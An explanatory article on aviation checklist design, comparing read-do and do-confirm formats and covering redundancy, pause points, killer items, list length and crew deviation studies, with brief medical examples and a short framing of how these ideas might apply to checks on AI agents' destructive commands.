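# Checklist design in aviation and its use for AI agents: read-do and do-confirm formats, pause points and killer items

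## How a cockpit checklist works

A cockpit checklist is a short written list of settings and actions that pilots go through at fixed stages of a flight, so that the aircraft is ready for the next stage. Most items concern the aircraft's configuration, meaning the position of everything the crew can set, such as the wing flaps, landing gear, fuel pumps, trim and lights. The checklist is meant to catch steps the crew has left out. For example, an airliner in perfect mechanical order can crash if the crew begins the takeoff with the flaps retracted, because the wing then gives too little lift at the speed at which the pilots expect to leave the ground.

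Cockpit checklists go back to the early years of flying. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA, mentions United States Air Service checklists from about 1920 that included the advice "do not trust any altitude instrument". It also reproduces a 1943 bomber checklist, which Degani and Wiener found very similar in concept and design to the airliner checklists of their own time.

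Section 121.315 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations requires airlines to have an approved "cockpit check procedure" for each type of aircraft they fly. The procedure must list every safety item that the crew has to verify before engine start, takeoff and landing, and in an emergency with an engine or another system. Crews must follow the procedure, and it must not make them rely on memory for the items. The rule's wording has hardly changed since 1990, and it does not specify the checklist's length, order, phrasing or method. Each airline decides these, usually by adapting the manufacturer's list, and submits the result to an inspector from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

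### Task-checklists, flows and the card

The normal checklist, used on ordinary flights, consists of several task-checklists, each for one phase of the flight, such as BEFORE START, TAXI, BEFORE TAKEOFF, CLIMB, DESCENT and BEFORE LANDING. The lists before takeoff, approach and landing matter most. Those three phases take up 27 per cent of an average flight and account for 76.3 per cent of the accidents in which the aircraft is lost, according to figures that Degani and Wiener cite. A pause point is a defined moment at which everyone stops and runs the list.

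At most airlines, pilots first set the aircraft up from memory, moving across each panel in a fixed order called a flow. They then use the checklist to verify the result, a method known as do-confirm. In the alternative, read-do, they read each item and then carry it out. The Flight Safety Foundation (2000), an independent safety organisation, advises that crews should usually run the normal checklist after the flow and use it to cross-check the safety-critical points. A checklist that follows a flow can therefore be much shorter than the flow. Airlines disagree about how short, but few would leave out a killer item, a step whose omission can by itself cause a disaster.

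At the time of the NASA study, the checklist was nearly always a paper card that a pilot held in one hand or clipped to the control column. The card is cheap and simple, but it has no pointer to separate finished items from the rest, keeps no record of skipped items, and is hard to read in a dark cockpit. Electronic checklists remove some of these defects. On the more advanced ones, the aircraft's sensors mark certain items, called sensed items, as done.

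In an airliner cockpit, one pilot flies the aircraft while the other handles the radio and much of the other work. The captain and first officer take turns in these roles, but the captain always stays in command. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the usual division of labour, in which the pilot flying calls for the checklist and the other pilot reads it. For example, when the captain is flying and calls for the TAXI checklist, the first officer reads "flaps" from the card. The captain looks at the flap lever and the indicator and announces the position they show. The first officer also looks before reading the next item, and announces when the list is complete. If the pilot flying forgets to call for the checklist, the other pilot should suggest it.

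In challenge and response, one person reads an item aloud and another answers with its state. Degani and Wiener use the term only for lists that verify finished work, but a crew can use the same exchange with a list that guides the work as they do it, so readers cannot tell from the term alone which kind of list a crew is using.

Airlines differ in who reads the checklist and who answers. *The Use and Design of Flightcrew Checklists and Manuals* (Turner and Huntley, 1991), a study for the FAA, compared the checklists and handbooks of six large airlines and nine smaller carriers. At one airline, the first officer read every normal checklist while the aircraft was stationary, and the pilot not flying read it once the aircraft was moving. Others printed a number beside each item to show which pilot should answer, and some did not specify. Several required both pilots to answer certain items,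 which adds a safeguard but also distracts the pilot who is flying.

Non-normal checklists cover malfunctions and emergencies. Airlines usually keep them in a separate manual, the quick reference handbook. A few emergency steps are too urgent to look up, so pilots must perform these steps, called memory items, before they open the checklist. Manufacturers and airlines often divide non-normal checklists into "abnormal" and "emergency", but Turner and Huntley found that manufacturers could classify the same procedure differently. The training company FlightSafety Canada defined the two terms in definitions that the Flight Safety Foundation reprinted in 1995. Under these definitions, a backup or alternate system keeps the aircraft acceptably airworthy in an abnormal situation, while an emergency may require immediate and precise action from the crew.

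Degani and Wiener see frequency of use as the main difference between normal and non-normal checklists. Crews very rarely open a non-normal list on a passenger flight, and when they do, everyone knows that a mistake could turn a fault into an accident. A short-haul crew may run the normal lists three to ten times a day, nearly always with the aircraft already set correctly. That makes it hard to stay attentive, which is why such a routine document proved worth studying.

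### Two kinds of redundancy

Degani and Wiener describe the checklist as a source of redundancy, like the spare systems engineers give an aircraft to protect it against failure. They name two kinds. In configuration redundancy (called set-up redundancy in the journal version of the study, *Cockpit Checklists*), the crew sets the aircraft up from memory and then verifies it against the card, so each listed item gets attention twice. In mutual redundancy, the pilots watch each other while they run the list, and one can catch what the other has missed.

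A checklist works best when the causes of the original error don't also affect the check. Suppose, using invented figures, that a crew forgets to set the flaps on one flight in 1,000, and that a pilot running the checklist overlooks a wrong setting one time in ten. If the two lapses are independent, the aircraft reaches the runway without flaps set on one flight in 10,000. But the hurry that made the crew forget may also make them careless with the checklist. If they overlook half of the wrong settings on such flights, the rate rises to one in 2,000.

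Degani and Wiener saw both redundancies disappear while the crew went on reading and answering as usual. In some cockpits the pilot reading the checklist never looked up from the card at the control, so only one person was checking it. The pilot flying often answered as soon as he heard the item, without looking. This was clearest in busy phases such as the approach. He was then relying on his memory of having set the control, which the checklist is supposed to test.

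Crew size also affects how a checklist is run. Older airliners carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots, read much of the list and could see most of the controls. After manufacturers eliminated that position, several airlines allowed the pilot not flying to read and answer the items alone in certain phases, which removed the mutual redundancy. Several airline managers told Degani and Wiener that the paper list, run by challenge and response, fell below expected standards in two-pilot cockpits.

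### Why research began only in the late 1980s

In 1969, after a Pan American Boeing 707 crashed on a takeoff without flaps, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, recommended a review of airline checklists to ensure that each one reminded the crew of all critical items immediately before takeoff. The Board first treated checklist design as a human factors problem, a question of how people work with equipment and procedures, 18 years later.

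Three accidents within 15 months changed that. In May 1987 an Air New Orleans commuter aircraft crashed just after takeoff because the crew had not applied full takeoff power. Northwest Flight 255 crashed at Detroit in August 1987 and Delta Flight 1141 at Dallas-Fort Worth a year later, both after taking off without flaps or slats (the panels on the front edge of the wing that add lift) extended. The NTSB listed misuse of the checklist among the probable causes of all three accidents. The journal version of the study lists three accidents over 25 months, replacing the Air New Orleans crash with a USAir accident at LaGuardia.

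Earl Wiener of the University of Miami, who later wrote the NASA study with Asaf Degani, was an expert witness at the hearing on the Northwest accident. He told the Board that he knew of no human factors research on how to design a checklist. A search of American and Western European databases largely confirmed this, finding some experiments on future, computer-based checklists but almost nothing on the ones pilots were using.

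Part of the reason seems to be that checklists looked too simple to study. Degani and Wiener report that people in the industry asked them more than once what there was to study. The regulation also gave researchers no design standard to test, and FAA inspectors had no internal criteria, so each could approve or reject a checklist according to personal views. After the Northwest crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to find out whether any way of presenting a checklist helped its users perform better. The FAA commissioned Turner and Huntley's study in response.

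### What Degani and Wiener did

They began by studying how the paper card read, but soon concluded that print and layout were only the superficial part of the problem. The harder questions were what the checklist was for and why some pilots misused or ignored it. They used three kinds of evidence to answer those questions.

The researchers' main method was direct observation. They sat in the spare cockpit seat on 72 flights of one US airline, which flew Boeing 737s and 757s, and watched 42 crews over about 140 flight hours. To avoid influencing the crews, they did not tell them exactly what they were looking for and took no notes during the flights. They also watched crews in Airbus simulators. The real flights let them observe ordinary operations in which nothing went wrong, which accident reports do not cover. However, their observations of real flights all came from a single airline and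 were written down afterward from memory.

They then interviewed 15 pilots, ten captains and five first officers, from seven major US carriers. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, coordinated the interviews, and the researchers promised to destroy their notes afterwards, so pilots could admit to shortcuts without fearing for their jobs. However, a sample of 15 is too small to represent the whole profession.

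The last source was written reports from the NTSB's accident database, the International Civil Aviation Organization's database of some 12,000 accident reports, and NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and controllers report their own mistakes and near misses. The NASA reports are voluntary, so they reflect what people chose to report. Degani and Wiener did not analyse any of the reports statistically, explaining that most accident reports record how the event ended but not which checklist error contributed to it. They quote the pilots' accounts only as illustrations.

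The study is therefore good evidence that a habit exists and of how it leads to trouble, but it cannot show how common any habit is across the industry. Turner and Huntley counted the problems described in 195 voluntary reports about checklists. They found an interruption or distraction in 113 and poor crew coordination in 74, with many reports counted in several categories. But these reports came from the same NASA system, and Turner and Huntley also warn that the sample may not be representative.

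### Later guidance, and a different user

Degani and Wiener ended with design guidelines, and official guidance grew from them. In 1992, according to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations*, NASA published Degani's *On the Typography of Flight-Deck Documentation*, which covers legible print. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's CAP 676, in its third edition since 2006, covers emergency and abnormal checklists and includes an audit tool that operators can use to grade their own. The FAA's guidance is in Order 8900.1, its handbook for inspectors, which covers everything from type size to the methods an inspector may accept, according to a passage quoted in PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023). The surgeon Atul Gawande took advice from Daniel Boorman, a checklist specialist at Boeing, while leading the World Health Organization's work on its surgical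 safety checklist.

Degani and Wiener expected most of their principles to apply in other high-risk work, from shipping to medical care, although they had observed only cockpits. An AI agent is a more distant case than a surgeon, because pilots' checklists were designed around human memory, human attention and the presence of a second person in the cockpit. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system) or database queries. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which passes the model's proposed actions to the tools and can hold them back. A destructive command deletes or overwrites something that is impossible or very difficult to restore. Applying checklist rules to such commands means deciding when the agent should stop, what should be checked, and whether the model, the harness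 or a person should do the checking.

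## Read-do and do-confirm: two ways to run a list

The two formats are easiest to compare when a crew runs the same list both ways. *Checklist Discipline* (Albright, 2018) reproduces a 16-item list that one operator of the Gulfstream G150, a small business jet, uses after starting the engines. The items include the heating that keeps ice off the outside sensors, the cabin signs, the battery, the generators, the flight controls and the nose-wheel steering.

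When a crew runs this list as do-confirm, the captain works across the panels from memory, completes all 16 steps, and then calls for the checklist. The first officer reads "probes heat" from the card. Both pilots look at the switch, the captain says it is in automatic, and the first officer reads the next item. They move a control only if it is in the wrong position. After the last item, the nose-wheel steering, the first officer announces that the checklist is complete.

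When the crew runs the list as read-do, the captain calls for it before touching any controls. The first officer reads "probes heat". The captain tests the heating, turns the switch to automatic and announces the new position. The first officer checks that the switch has moved before reading the next item. The list ends with the same announcement, but the crew attends to each control once instead of twice.

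A cockpit voice recorder would pick up the same questions and answers whether a crew is using read-do or do-confirm, so an observer has to watch the crew's hands to tell which format it is.

### One name for opposite methods

Atul Gawande uses the names read-do and do-confirm in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009), where he reports the advice of Boeing's Daniel Boorman. Aviation writers use several other names. Degani and Wiener called do-confirm "challenge-response" and read-do the "do-list", although they thought "challenge-verification-response" and "call-do-response" would be more accurate. The FAA's Order 8900.1, as Albright summarises it, calls do-confirm "do-verify" and read-do "challenge-do-verify". Both FAA names end in "verify", but only the name for read-do puts a challenge before the "do".

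"Challenge-response" is the most confusing term, because Albright, a pilot and former examiner, uses it for read-do, while Degani and Wiener use it for do-confirm.

| Source | Read-do | Do-confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Degani and Wiener | do-list | challenge-response |
| FAA Order 8900.1 | challenge-do-verify | do-verify |
| Albright | challenge/response | flow |
| Gawande | read-do | do-confirm |

### What the second look is worth

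Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot leaves a particular step out of the flow on one flight in 200, and then fails to notice the wrong setting one time in 20 when checking it. If the two lapses are independent, the step remains undone on one flight in 4,000.

That calculation assumes the pilot looks. An answer given from expectation, without looking, catches nothing. Let *s* be the share of answers that come from expectation, and *m* the share of wrong settings that a pilot overlooks when looking. The check then misses *s* + (1 − *s*)*m* of all wrong settings. With *m* at one in 20, the results are:

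| Answers from expectation | Wrong settings the check misses | Flights with the step undone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 in 4,000 |
| One in five | 24% | 1 in 833 |
| Half | 52.5% | 1 in 381 |
| All | 100% | 1 in 200 |

A crew with no checklist would do as well as the crew in the bottom row. The formula also shows that an airline should focus on reducing the number of answers that come from expectation. If one answer in five comes from expectation, halving that number would improve the result from 1 in 833 to 1 in 1,379. Making pilots five times better at spotting a wrong setting would improve it only to 1 in 962.

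Adding more checks helps little if the same expectation affects all of them. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes the loss of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in 2005. Someone, apparently a maintenance worker, had left the cabin pressurisation set to manual. The pilots missed the setting during their preflight work and again on the BEFORE START and AFTER TAKEOFF checklists. They passed out from lack of oxygen during the climb, and all 121 people on board died. With the assumed figures above, three independent checks would let a wrong setting through on one flight in 80,000.

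*Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a milder case from an ordinary flight. On a few of the airline's 737s, the first officer had to switch the pressurisation to flight mode after engine start. On one of these aircraft the first officer left out this step, perhaps from habit on the more common version. The crew then ran two checklists that covered the pressurisation panel and missed the error both times.

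### What read-do offers instead

Degani and Wiener point out that a read-do list has no configuration redundancy, because the pilot sets each control only when its item is read. The other pilot can still watch, so mutual redundancy remains.

With a read-do list, nobody has to remember the steps, and the pilots do them in the sequence on the card. According to Albright's summary of the FAA order, read-do also keeps both pilots involved and lets the second pilot agree to an action before the first one takes it. The FAA order also lists drawbacks. Read-do is rigid, the pilots cannot work on separate tasks at the same time, and nobody goes back to check for missed steps. Do-confirm lets each pilot work through a flow alone, which is quick and spreads the workload.

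An interruption does more harm to a read-do list than to a do-confirm list. Suppose a radio call comes in just after the first officer has read "generator load" and before the captain has looked at it. When they return to the list, each may believe the item is finished and go on to the next. If a call interrupts a flow instead, the crew still has the checklist to run, and may catch the missed item then. Degani and Wiener found read-do in wide use on military transports with a scroll checklist, a strip of paper that the pilot winds past a marker line. The marker shows which item the crew has reached, which partly makes up for this weakness.

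Which format prevents more errors depends on how well the crew remembers the steps. Degani and Wiener quote estimates that Swain and Guttman made for nuclear power plants in 1983. Operators working from a written list make an error on about one item in 100 if they cannot tick items off, and on about three in 1,000 if they can. Those figures may not hold in a cockpit, but they allow a rough comparison. A do-confirm check that misses 24 per cent of wrong settings, as in the table's second row, does better than a read-do list without ticks if pilots leave the step out of their flow less than once in 24 times. It does better than a read-do list with ticks if they leave it out less than once in 80 times. A short-haul pilot who performs the same flow several times a day could plausibly meet either threshold, but someone who last did the task a year ago probably could not.

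### A pilot's case for read-do

Albright argues that crews should use read-do for almost everything, and he tested two common objections to it. One is that it takes too long. He asked two experienced G150 pilots to time both methods on the 16-item list. Over a series of trials, read-do took 1 minute 33 seconds and do-confirm took 2 minutes 17 seconds. He reports similar results from other cockpits.

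The times are believable, but the trial mainly shows that a long do-confirm list is slow. The list covered the whole after-start procedure, so the do-confirm crew had to go through everything twice. A do-confirm list with only the few most important items would take less time to read and could reverse the result.

The other objection is that do-confirm is safer because the crew covers the list twice. Albright had an experienced crew use do-confirm for a month on the 22-item after-start list of a larger Gulfstream, the GIV. They usually got every step right but occasionally missed an item or two. The next month they used read-do and missed nothing. Albright calls the results anecdotal, and he does not say how many items the crew missed in total. The crew also had a month's practice with the list before switching to read-do, and they may have been more careful because they were in a trial.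 Albright says government and private studies also favour read-do, but he does not name them.

His main accident example does not settle the question either. In 2014 a GIV crashed at Hanscom Field in Massachusetts, killing all seven people on board, because the crew had not released the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. The engine-start checklist included the lock, and the after-start checklist included a test of the flight controls that would have revealed it. But a pilot who had flown with the captain told investigators that the captain knew the lists by heart and did not normally ask for them. This is evidence against running lists from memory, which Albright regards as equivalent to having no list, but either format would have given the crew a chance to find the lock.

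His argument about pace is more persuasive. A pilot who has just finished a flow can answer "checked" or "set" as fast as the other pilot can read. With read-do, the captain has to move each switch before answering, so the crew can't run the list faster than they can do the steps.

### Choosing a format

Degani and Wiener, citing a 1989 Boeing survey of 20 airlines, found that most carriers favoured either do-confirm or a combination of the two formats. In the combined version, crews typically used read-do for ENGINE START, AFTER TAKEOFF and SECURE (the list for leaving the aircraft shut down and safe). The FAA order allows both formats for normal checklists, according to the passage Albright quotes. For emergencies, it directs inspectors not to accept do-confirm unless the airline has "substantial evidence" that it works, according to a passage in PRISM.

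Degani and Wiener do not explain why airlines chose those three lists for read-do, but the differences between the formats suggest some reasons.

The choice between the two formats depends mostly on how often the crew does the task. Do-confirm requires a reliable flow, which pilots build by repeating the same movements on every flight. They have no such habit for a rare task, so they would miss too many steps for a check at the end to catch.

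The order of the steps matters because a check afterwards shows where the controls are but not the order in which the pilot moved them. Engine start is the clearest case. In one report to NASA that Degani and Wiener quote, maintenance workers had left an airliner's three start levers in the idle position. These levers control the fuel, and pilots should move them to idle only after the starter has brought the engine up to speed. The crew started an engine without noticing, and its temperature rose to its limit or just below. Idle is the correct position once an engine is running, so a check after the start would have found nothing wrong.

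The crew also needs time to fix whatever the check finds. A pilot who discovers during the BEFORE TAKEOFF checklist that the flaps are still up can extend them before the omission does any harm. The check comes too late if an omission has already caused damage.

A reasonable rule is therefore to use do-confirm when the crew does the task often, the order matters little and a missed step can still be corrected at the check, and to use read-do otherwise. The BEFORE TAKEOFF list meets all three conditions. ENGINE START does not, because its steps must be done in order. Order also matters to some extent in SECURE, because a pilot who switches off the electrical power too early can no longer operate or check whatever depends on it. Emergency lists suit read-do because crews seldom perform them.

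The AFTER TAKEOFF checklist does not fit the rule, which would recommend do-confirm because crews run the list on every flight, its order is fairly obvious, and they can usually correct an omission during the climb. The airlines that used read-do may have been trying to save attention, since one pilot is flying and the other has little time to go over the panels twice. Albright prefers to do the urgent steps from memory, because both pilots should be looking outside. He believes the FAA order supports him, but the sentence he quotes only exempts the after-takeoff and after-landing lists from the requirement that one pilot reads and another answers. It does not specify whether pilots do the steps before or after reading the list.

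### Variants in medicine

Medicine uses both formats and some that fall between them. An anaesthetist checking an anaesthetic machine before an operation typically works alone with a read-do list. For one item on a published list, the user sets the oxygen flow to five litres a minute and records whether the oxygen analyser approaches 100 per cent. The list has a fixed order and protects against forgetting a step, but no second person is watching to catch an item ticked carelessly.

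In the pause before surgery, the team uses a do-confirm list. One person reads the items and several people answer, each for their own part of the work. For example, the nurse confirms that the equipment is available and the anaesthetist confirms that blood is available. Other medical lists, such as the one for a patient whose airway is hard to keep open, are flowcharts in which the result of one step determines the next.

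With the checklist for inserting a central line, a tube into a large vein, the doctor works from memory while a nurse verifies each step against the list as it happens. The steps are to wash the hands, clean the patient's skin, drape the patient, put on sterile clothing and cover the site with a sterile dressing. Like do-confirm, this method adds a second check, but it does so while a mistake can still be corrected. If the nurse asked about hand-washing only after the tube was in, it would be too late to prevent an infection.

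Albright retells Gawande's account of this list at Johns Hopkins Hospital. For a month nurses only watched, and doctors skipped at least one step in more than a third of cases. The hospital then authorised the nurses to stop any doctor who skipped a step. Over the following year, the share of patients who had a line infection within ten days fell from 11 per cent to zero, and only two infections occurred in the 15 months after that. The hospital estimated that it had prevented 43 infections and eight deaths. These figures compare one hospital before and after the change, and the nurses received their new authority together with the list, so the figures don't show how much the list would have achieved without that authority.

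### How crews mix the two formats

Crews do not always run a list in the format the airline chose. On the flights that Degani and Wiener observed, several pilots read out a few items at once, and the other pilot then answered them all. This saves time, but the crew has to remember which items were in the batch and whether they covered them all, which a checklist is meant to make unnecessary. Swain and Guttman had seen the same habit in nuclear plants, where operators carried out several steps and then ticked them all off at once.

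When the lists were long, pilots also tended to set controls as they read. They would read out an item, such as the lights, the heating for the airspeed sensors or the transponder (which identifies the aircraft to radar), and then move the switch. Degani and Wiener accepted that these items were not always critical, but warned that the habit could easily spread to critical ones.

A crew that skips the flow and works from the card turns a do-confirm list into a read-do list, and the card is usually too short for that. If the flow has 20 steps and the card lists the five most important, the crew has no prompt for the other 15. They also lose the second check of those five.

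### What Dismukes and Berman counted

Dismukes and Berman recorded how closely crews follow their checklists on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, rode in the spare cockpit seat on 60 flights at three airlines, two American and one foreign. Scheduling problems limited him to two flights at one of the American airlines, so nearly all the evidence comes from the other two. He took notes during each flight and wrote them up immediately afterwards.

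He tried to record every departure from the airline's written procedures, however small. The study calls these departures "deviations" and mostly avoids the word "error", because some were sensible, such as delaying a routine call to answer air traffic control. He recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight, with a range from one to 38. Checklists accounted for 194, monitoring (keeping track of the aircraft and of what the other pilot is doing) for 391, and "primary procedures" (operating the aircraft itself) for 314. The table also shows how many deviations someone caught and corrected.

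| Deviation | Observed | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| **Checklist use** | **194** | **28** |
| Do-confirm list run as read-do | 48 | 1 |
| Answer given without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Item omitted, incomplete or wrong | 42 | 6 |
| List started at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| List run from memory | 17 | 0 |
| List not called for | 13 | 10 |
| **Monitoring** | **391** | **22** |
| Required callout late or missing | 211 | 12 |
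| Required verification missing | 113 | 1 |
| Failure to watch the aircraft's state or position | 67 | 9 |
| **Primary procedures** | **314** | **111** |
| Setting of aircraft systems | 62 | 32 |
| Planning for or handling contingencies | 57 | 3 |
| Coordination between the pilots | 56 | 5 |
| Use of the flight management computer | 40 | 16 |
| Coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Use of the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
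| Conducting an unstabilised approach | 10 | 0 |
| Coordination with ground staff | 8 | 0 |
| Planning or flying the flight profile | 7 | 4 |
| Sideways departure from the flight path | 7 | 3 |
| Coordination with flight attendants | 6 | 3 |
| Aircraft configuration | 4 | 3 |
| Vertical departure from the flight path | 3 | 2 |
| Too long with eyes down on the automation | 2 | 0 |
| Airspeed | 1 | 1 |
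| **Total** | **899** | **161** |

A callout is a phrase a pilot has to say at a particular moment. Most of the late or missing callouts were the announcement that the aircraft had 1,000 feet to go before levelling off. In an unstabilised approach, the speed, descent, engine power or landing configuration is outside the airline's limits.

The most common checklist deviation was running a do-confirm list as read-do, with 48 cases in the final report. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, a preliminary presentation by Dismukes and Berman (2008), gave the number as 46.

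Dismukes and Berman estimate that deviations occurred on well under one per cent of all opportunities. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses per flight, and a pilot could get each of them wrong in several ways. Running a list in the wrong format, however, can be counted only once per list. If the other airlines also used about ten lists per flight, Berman saw about 600 lists, and crews ran roughly one in 12 of them in the wrong format. This figure is rough, since some lists may not have been do-confirm at all, but the habit looks much more common than the overall rate suggests.

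Before one airline's In-range checklist, which crews run during the descent, the monitoring pilot performs a flow that includes turning on the seat belt sign, checking the pressurisation and scanning the flight instruments for signs of failure. The checklist repeats the first two items but omits the instrument scan, so a pilot who skips the flow and goes directly to the checklist never does the scan. Most crews ran this list as read-do, and Dismukes and Berman took this as a sign that the prescribed procedure may not suit the real conditions of a descent.

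### Why crews do it, and why nobody stops them

Berman and Dismukes think many people find it hard to make themselves check the same thing carefully twice within a short time. A pilot may see the second look as a waste of time and attention and merge the flow and the checklist into one sequence. Time pressure and the design of some lists make this more tempting. One list in the study repeated nearly every item of the flow, and pilots may have found it easier to do everything from the card. In their 2008 presentation, Dismukes and Berman also wondered whether some pilots had gone back to an old read-do procedure after the airline changed it. These are all conjectures, because the researchers did not discuss the deviations with the crews.

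Individual habit probably plays a part as well. Crews who made more checklist deviations before takeoff tended to make more later in the same flight, with a correlation of 0.54. Late flights did not have significantly more deviations of any kind, which suggests that an ordinary timetable may be enough to encourage shortcuts.

Someone caught only one of the 48 cases, but when a pilot forgot to call for a checklist, the crew corrected the mistake in 10 of 13 cases. Dismukes and Berman suggest that people are more likely to catch a deviation when its consequences are easy to notice. Pilots can easily notice the silence when nobody calls for a checklist. When a crew merges the flow with the list, however, both pilots hear the usual items and answers, and the controls named on the card end up in the right positions.

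Crews rarely caught other deviations either. They or someone else corrected 18 per cent of all deviations, including 35 per cent of those in primary procedures, 14 per cent in checklist use and 6 per cent in monitoring. Earlier studies found higher rates, with 36 per cent for errors on airline flights (Klinect and colleagues, 1999) and 63 per cent in a simulator (Thomas and Petrilli, 2006). Berman's rate is probably lower partly because he recorded very small deviations that the other pilot may have noticed and decided to ignore.

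Monitoring captains caught 27.9 per cent of first officers' deviations, but monitoring first officers caught only 12.1 per cent of captains'. Berman could not tell from his seat whether the first officers had failed to notice the deviations or had chosen not to speak. In either case, the mutual redundancy that remains under read-do is weaker when the captain sets the controls.

On the 31 flights where the researchers traced the consequences, 460 of 518 deviations had no effect except to weaken the safeguards. Another 44 left the aircraft in a state the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed or a wrongly set system, and one of these came from running a do-confirm list as read-do. Skipping the second look nearly always does no harm, which also helps the habit persist.

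Only one observer could go on each flight, so nobody could check the counts against a second person's. Berman noticed more checklist deviations on the aircraft he knew best, and he was sometimes too busy writing to see everything. The ranking of the categories is therefore less certain than the existence of the habits. These limitations less easily explain the low number of corrections for merged lists, since Berman had to notice each case to record that the crew hadn't corrected it.

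Berman and Dismukes doubt that reminding pilots to follow the procedure will achieve much. They want airlines to explain why pilots should check some things twice, state which answers pilots may give from memory, and remove unnecessary repetition between the flow and the card. One aircraft manufacturer already keeps its checklists as short as possible, which gives pilots less reason to use them in place of the flow.

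## Which items belong on the list, and how many

Airlines disagree about how much a checklist should cover, and Degani and Wiener describe two positions. Some argue that a checklist exists to verify that the crew has configured the aircraft correctly, so it should cover everything they have to configure. Others argue that crews rush or skip long checklists, so a checklist should include only the most important items, even though a mistake in an unlisted setting may then go unnoticed.

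People who agree that a checklist should include only important items still disagree about which items those are. Degani and Wiener give the example of the shoulder harness, the straps that hold a pilot's upper body against the seat. Some people in the industry consider it critical, while others reply that pilots fasten it automatically and that forgetting it is very unlikely to lead directly to an accident.

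Business aviation has the same dispute. Pope (1991), in *Checklists*, writes that corporate crews who often fly together tend to shorten their lists. They may run the complete list on the first flight of the day and, on later flights, a "shortened checklist" of only the items they consider essential for a routine flight.

### Why lists grow

Adding an item to a checklist is easier than removing one. When a pilot makes a mistake, a manager may decide that only a new item will stop others from repeating it. On one airline's 757s, the "no smoking" sign came on automatically as the landing gear went down, to save the pilots work in a busy phase of flight. The sign was the flight attendants' signal to prepare the cabin. After two landings with attendants still standing in the aisle, the airline's FAA inspector required pilots to switch the sign on by hand and added this step to the BEFORE LANDING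 checklist.

Degani and Wiener say a checklist becomes a "dumping site" when items are added to it in response to problems. The new item shows managers and regulators that someone has dealt with the problem, but it may make pilots take the whole list less seriously. Legal departments add to the pressure because they always prefer to include a doubtful item. Some managements seemed to keep very long lists mainly to reassure themselves and meet legal requirements.

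Airlines rarely delete anything from the manufacturer's checklist, according to *Perspectives in quality* (Weiser, Haynes and colleagues, 2010), a paper that Boeing's Daniel Boorman co-wrote about the World Health Organization (WHO) surgical checklist. The FAA typically requires an airline to submit its revised list to the manufacturer, to make sure that nothing essential is missing.

The resulting lists vary widely in length. The table combines Degani and Wiener's examples with two later ones. Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi observed 20 flights on one airline's 737s for *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* (2001). In *The Checklist Manifesto*, Gawande describes how Boorman took him through the lists in a Boeing 777 simulator.

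| Aircraft | Part of the flight covered | Items |
|---|---|---|
| DC-9-50 | Engine start, taxi and takeoff | 81 |
| Older airliners (longest example) | Before engine start, first flight of the day | 76 |
| Older airliners (longest example) | Before engine start, intermediate stops | 37 |
| Boeing 757, one airline | Engine start to before takeoff | 50 |
| Boeing 757, another airline | Engine start to before takeoff | 13 |
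| Boeing 737, one airline | Preflight | 13 |
| Boeing 777 | Preflight, before engine start and before taxi | 4, 6 and 5 |

The two 757 lists make the best comparison because they cover the same phases on the same type of aircraft, and Degani and Wiener left out items for equipment that only one airline had. Even so, the number of items is an imperfect measure of a list. In the 737 preflight flow, for example, the single item "Mode Control Panel" involves ten separate actions. An airline can make a list look shorter by combining items without reducing the crew's work.

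### The 757 rule and the trouble with alerts

According to Boeing's 1985 flight manual for the 757, the normal checklists include only steps whose omission "would have a direct and adverse impact on normal operation". They also leave out anything that the Engine Indication and Crew Alerting System (EICAS) already announces. EICAS monitors the aircraft and displays messages on a cockpit screen.

The Air Transport Association, an airline trade organisation, recommended the same policy in 1986. It added that a normal checklist should contain only the cues a trained pilot needs to verify the work. Its wording is so close to Boeing's that the two statements are probably not independent.

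Some airlines that flew the 757 had their crews check items that the computer was also monitoring. Supporters of leaving these items off the checklist argued that a computer monitors far more reliably than a person, and that a shorter list means less work and fewer distractions. Opponents replied that computers fail too, pointing to the Northwest and Delta crashes, in which the systems that should have warned the crews about the flaps failed.

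Those crashes are good evidence that an airline should not rely on a warning alone for the flaps. They are weaker evidence for keeping every monitored item on the card, since the checklist did not prevent either crash. The Delta crew read the flaps item aloud and gave the expected response while the flaps were still up.

An alert can also fail because of how the crew uses it. In one report that Degani and Wiener quote, an airliner left San Diego with two doors open. The tower told the pilots that someone had seen an open hatch, and the cabin was not pressurising. When the captain called up the stored EICAS messages, both doors were listed. One of the pilots had cleared the screen before engine start, as the airline had trained him to do. He believed that any message still relevant would reappear automatically, but the door messages did not. An informal survey of his colleagues suggested that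 others shared his belief.

Suppose a warning fails one time in 100 and a crew reading the checklist overlooks a wrong setting one time in ten. If the failures are independent, one wrong setting in 1,000 gets past both. Removing the item from the checklist raises this to one in 100. The airline may accept that for a minor setting in return for a shorter list, but it should not for the flaps, which Boeing kept on the 777's BEFORE TAKEOFF checklist. An alert is therefore a reason to give an item lower priority, but the designer still has to consider how much harm a missed setting would do.

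### From pilots' slang to a design principle

"Killer items" began as some pilots' slang for the checklist items they considered critical. A short-haul crew with a long list to run many times a day might check only those items. Pilots at the airline with the 81-item DC-9 list told Degani and Wiener that they were worried about poor checklist discipline on short flights. Long-haul pilots objected less to long lists, because they ran them only once or twice a day and had few places to land over the ocean if they had forgotten something.

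Degani and Wiener also used the term when they advised FAA inspectors to be sensitive to differences between airlines but to accept no compromise on the killer items. They recommended putting the most critical items near the start of a list and repeating one or two of them on a later one. By 2001, Loukopoulos and colleagues were describing the checklist itself as the part of the flow that contains only the killer items. At the airline they observed, the crew completed a preflight flow of more than 50 items and then verified 13 of them.

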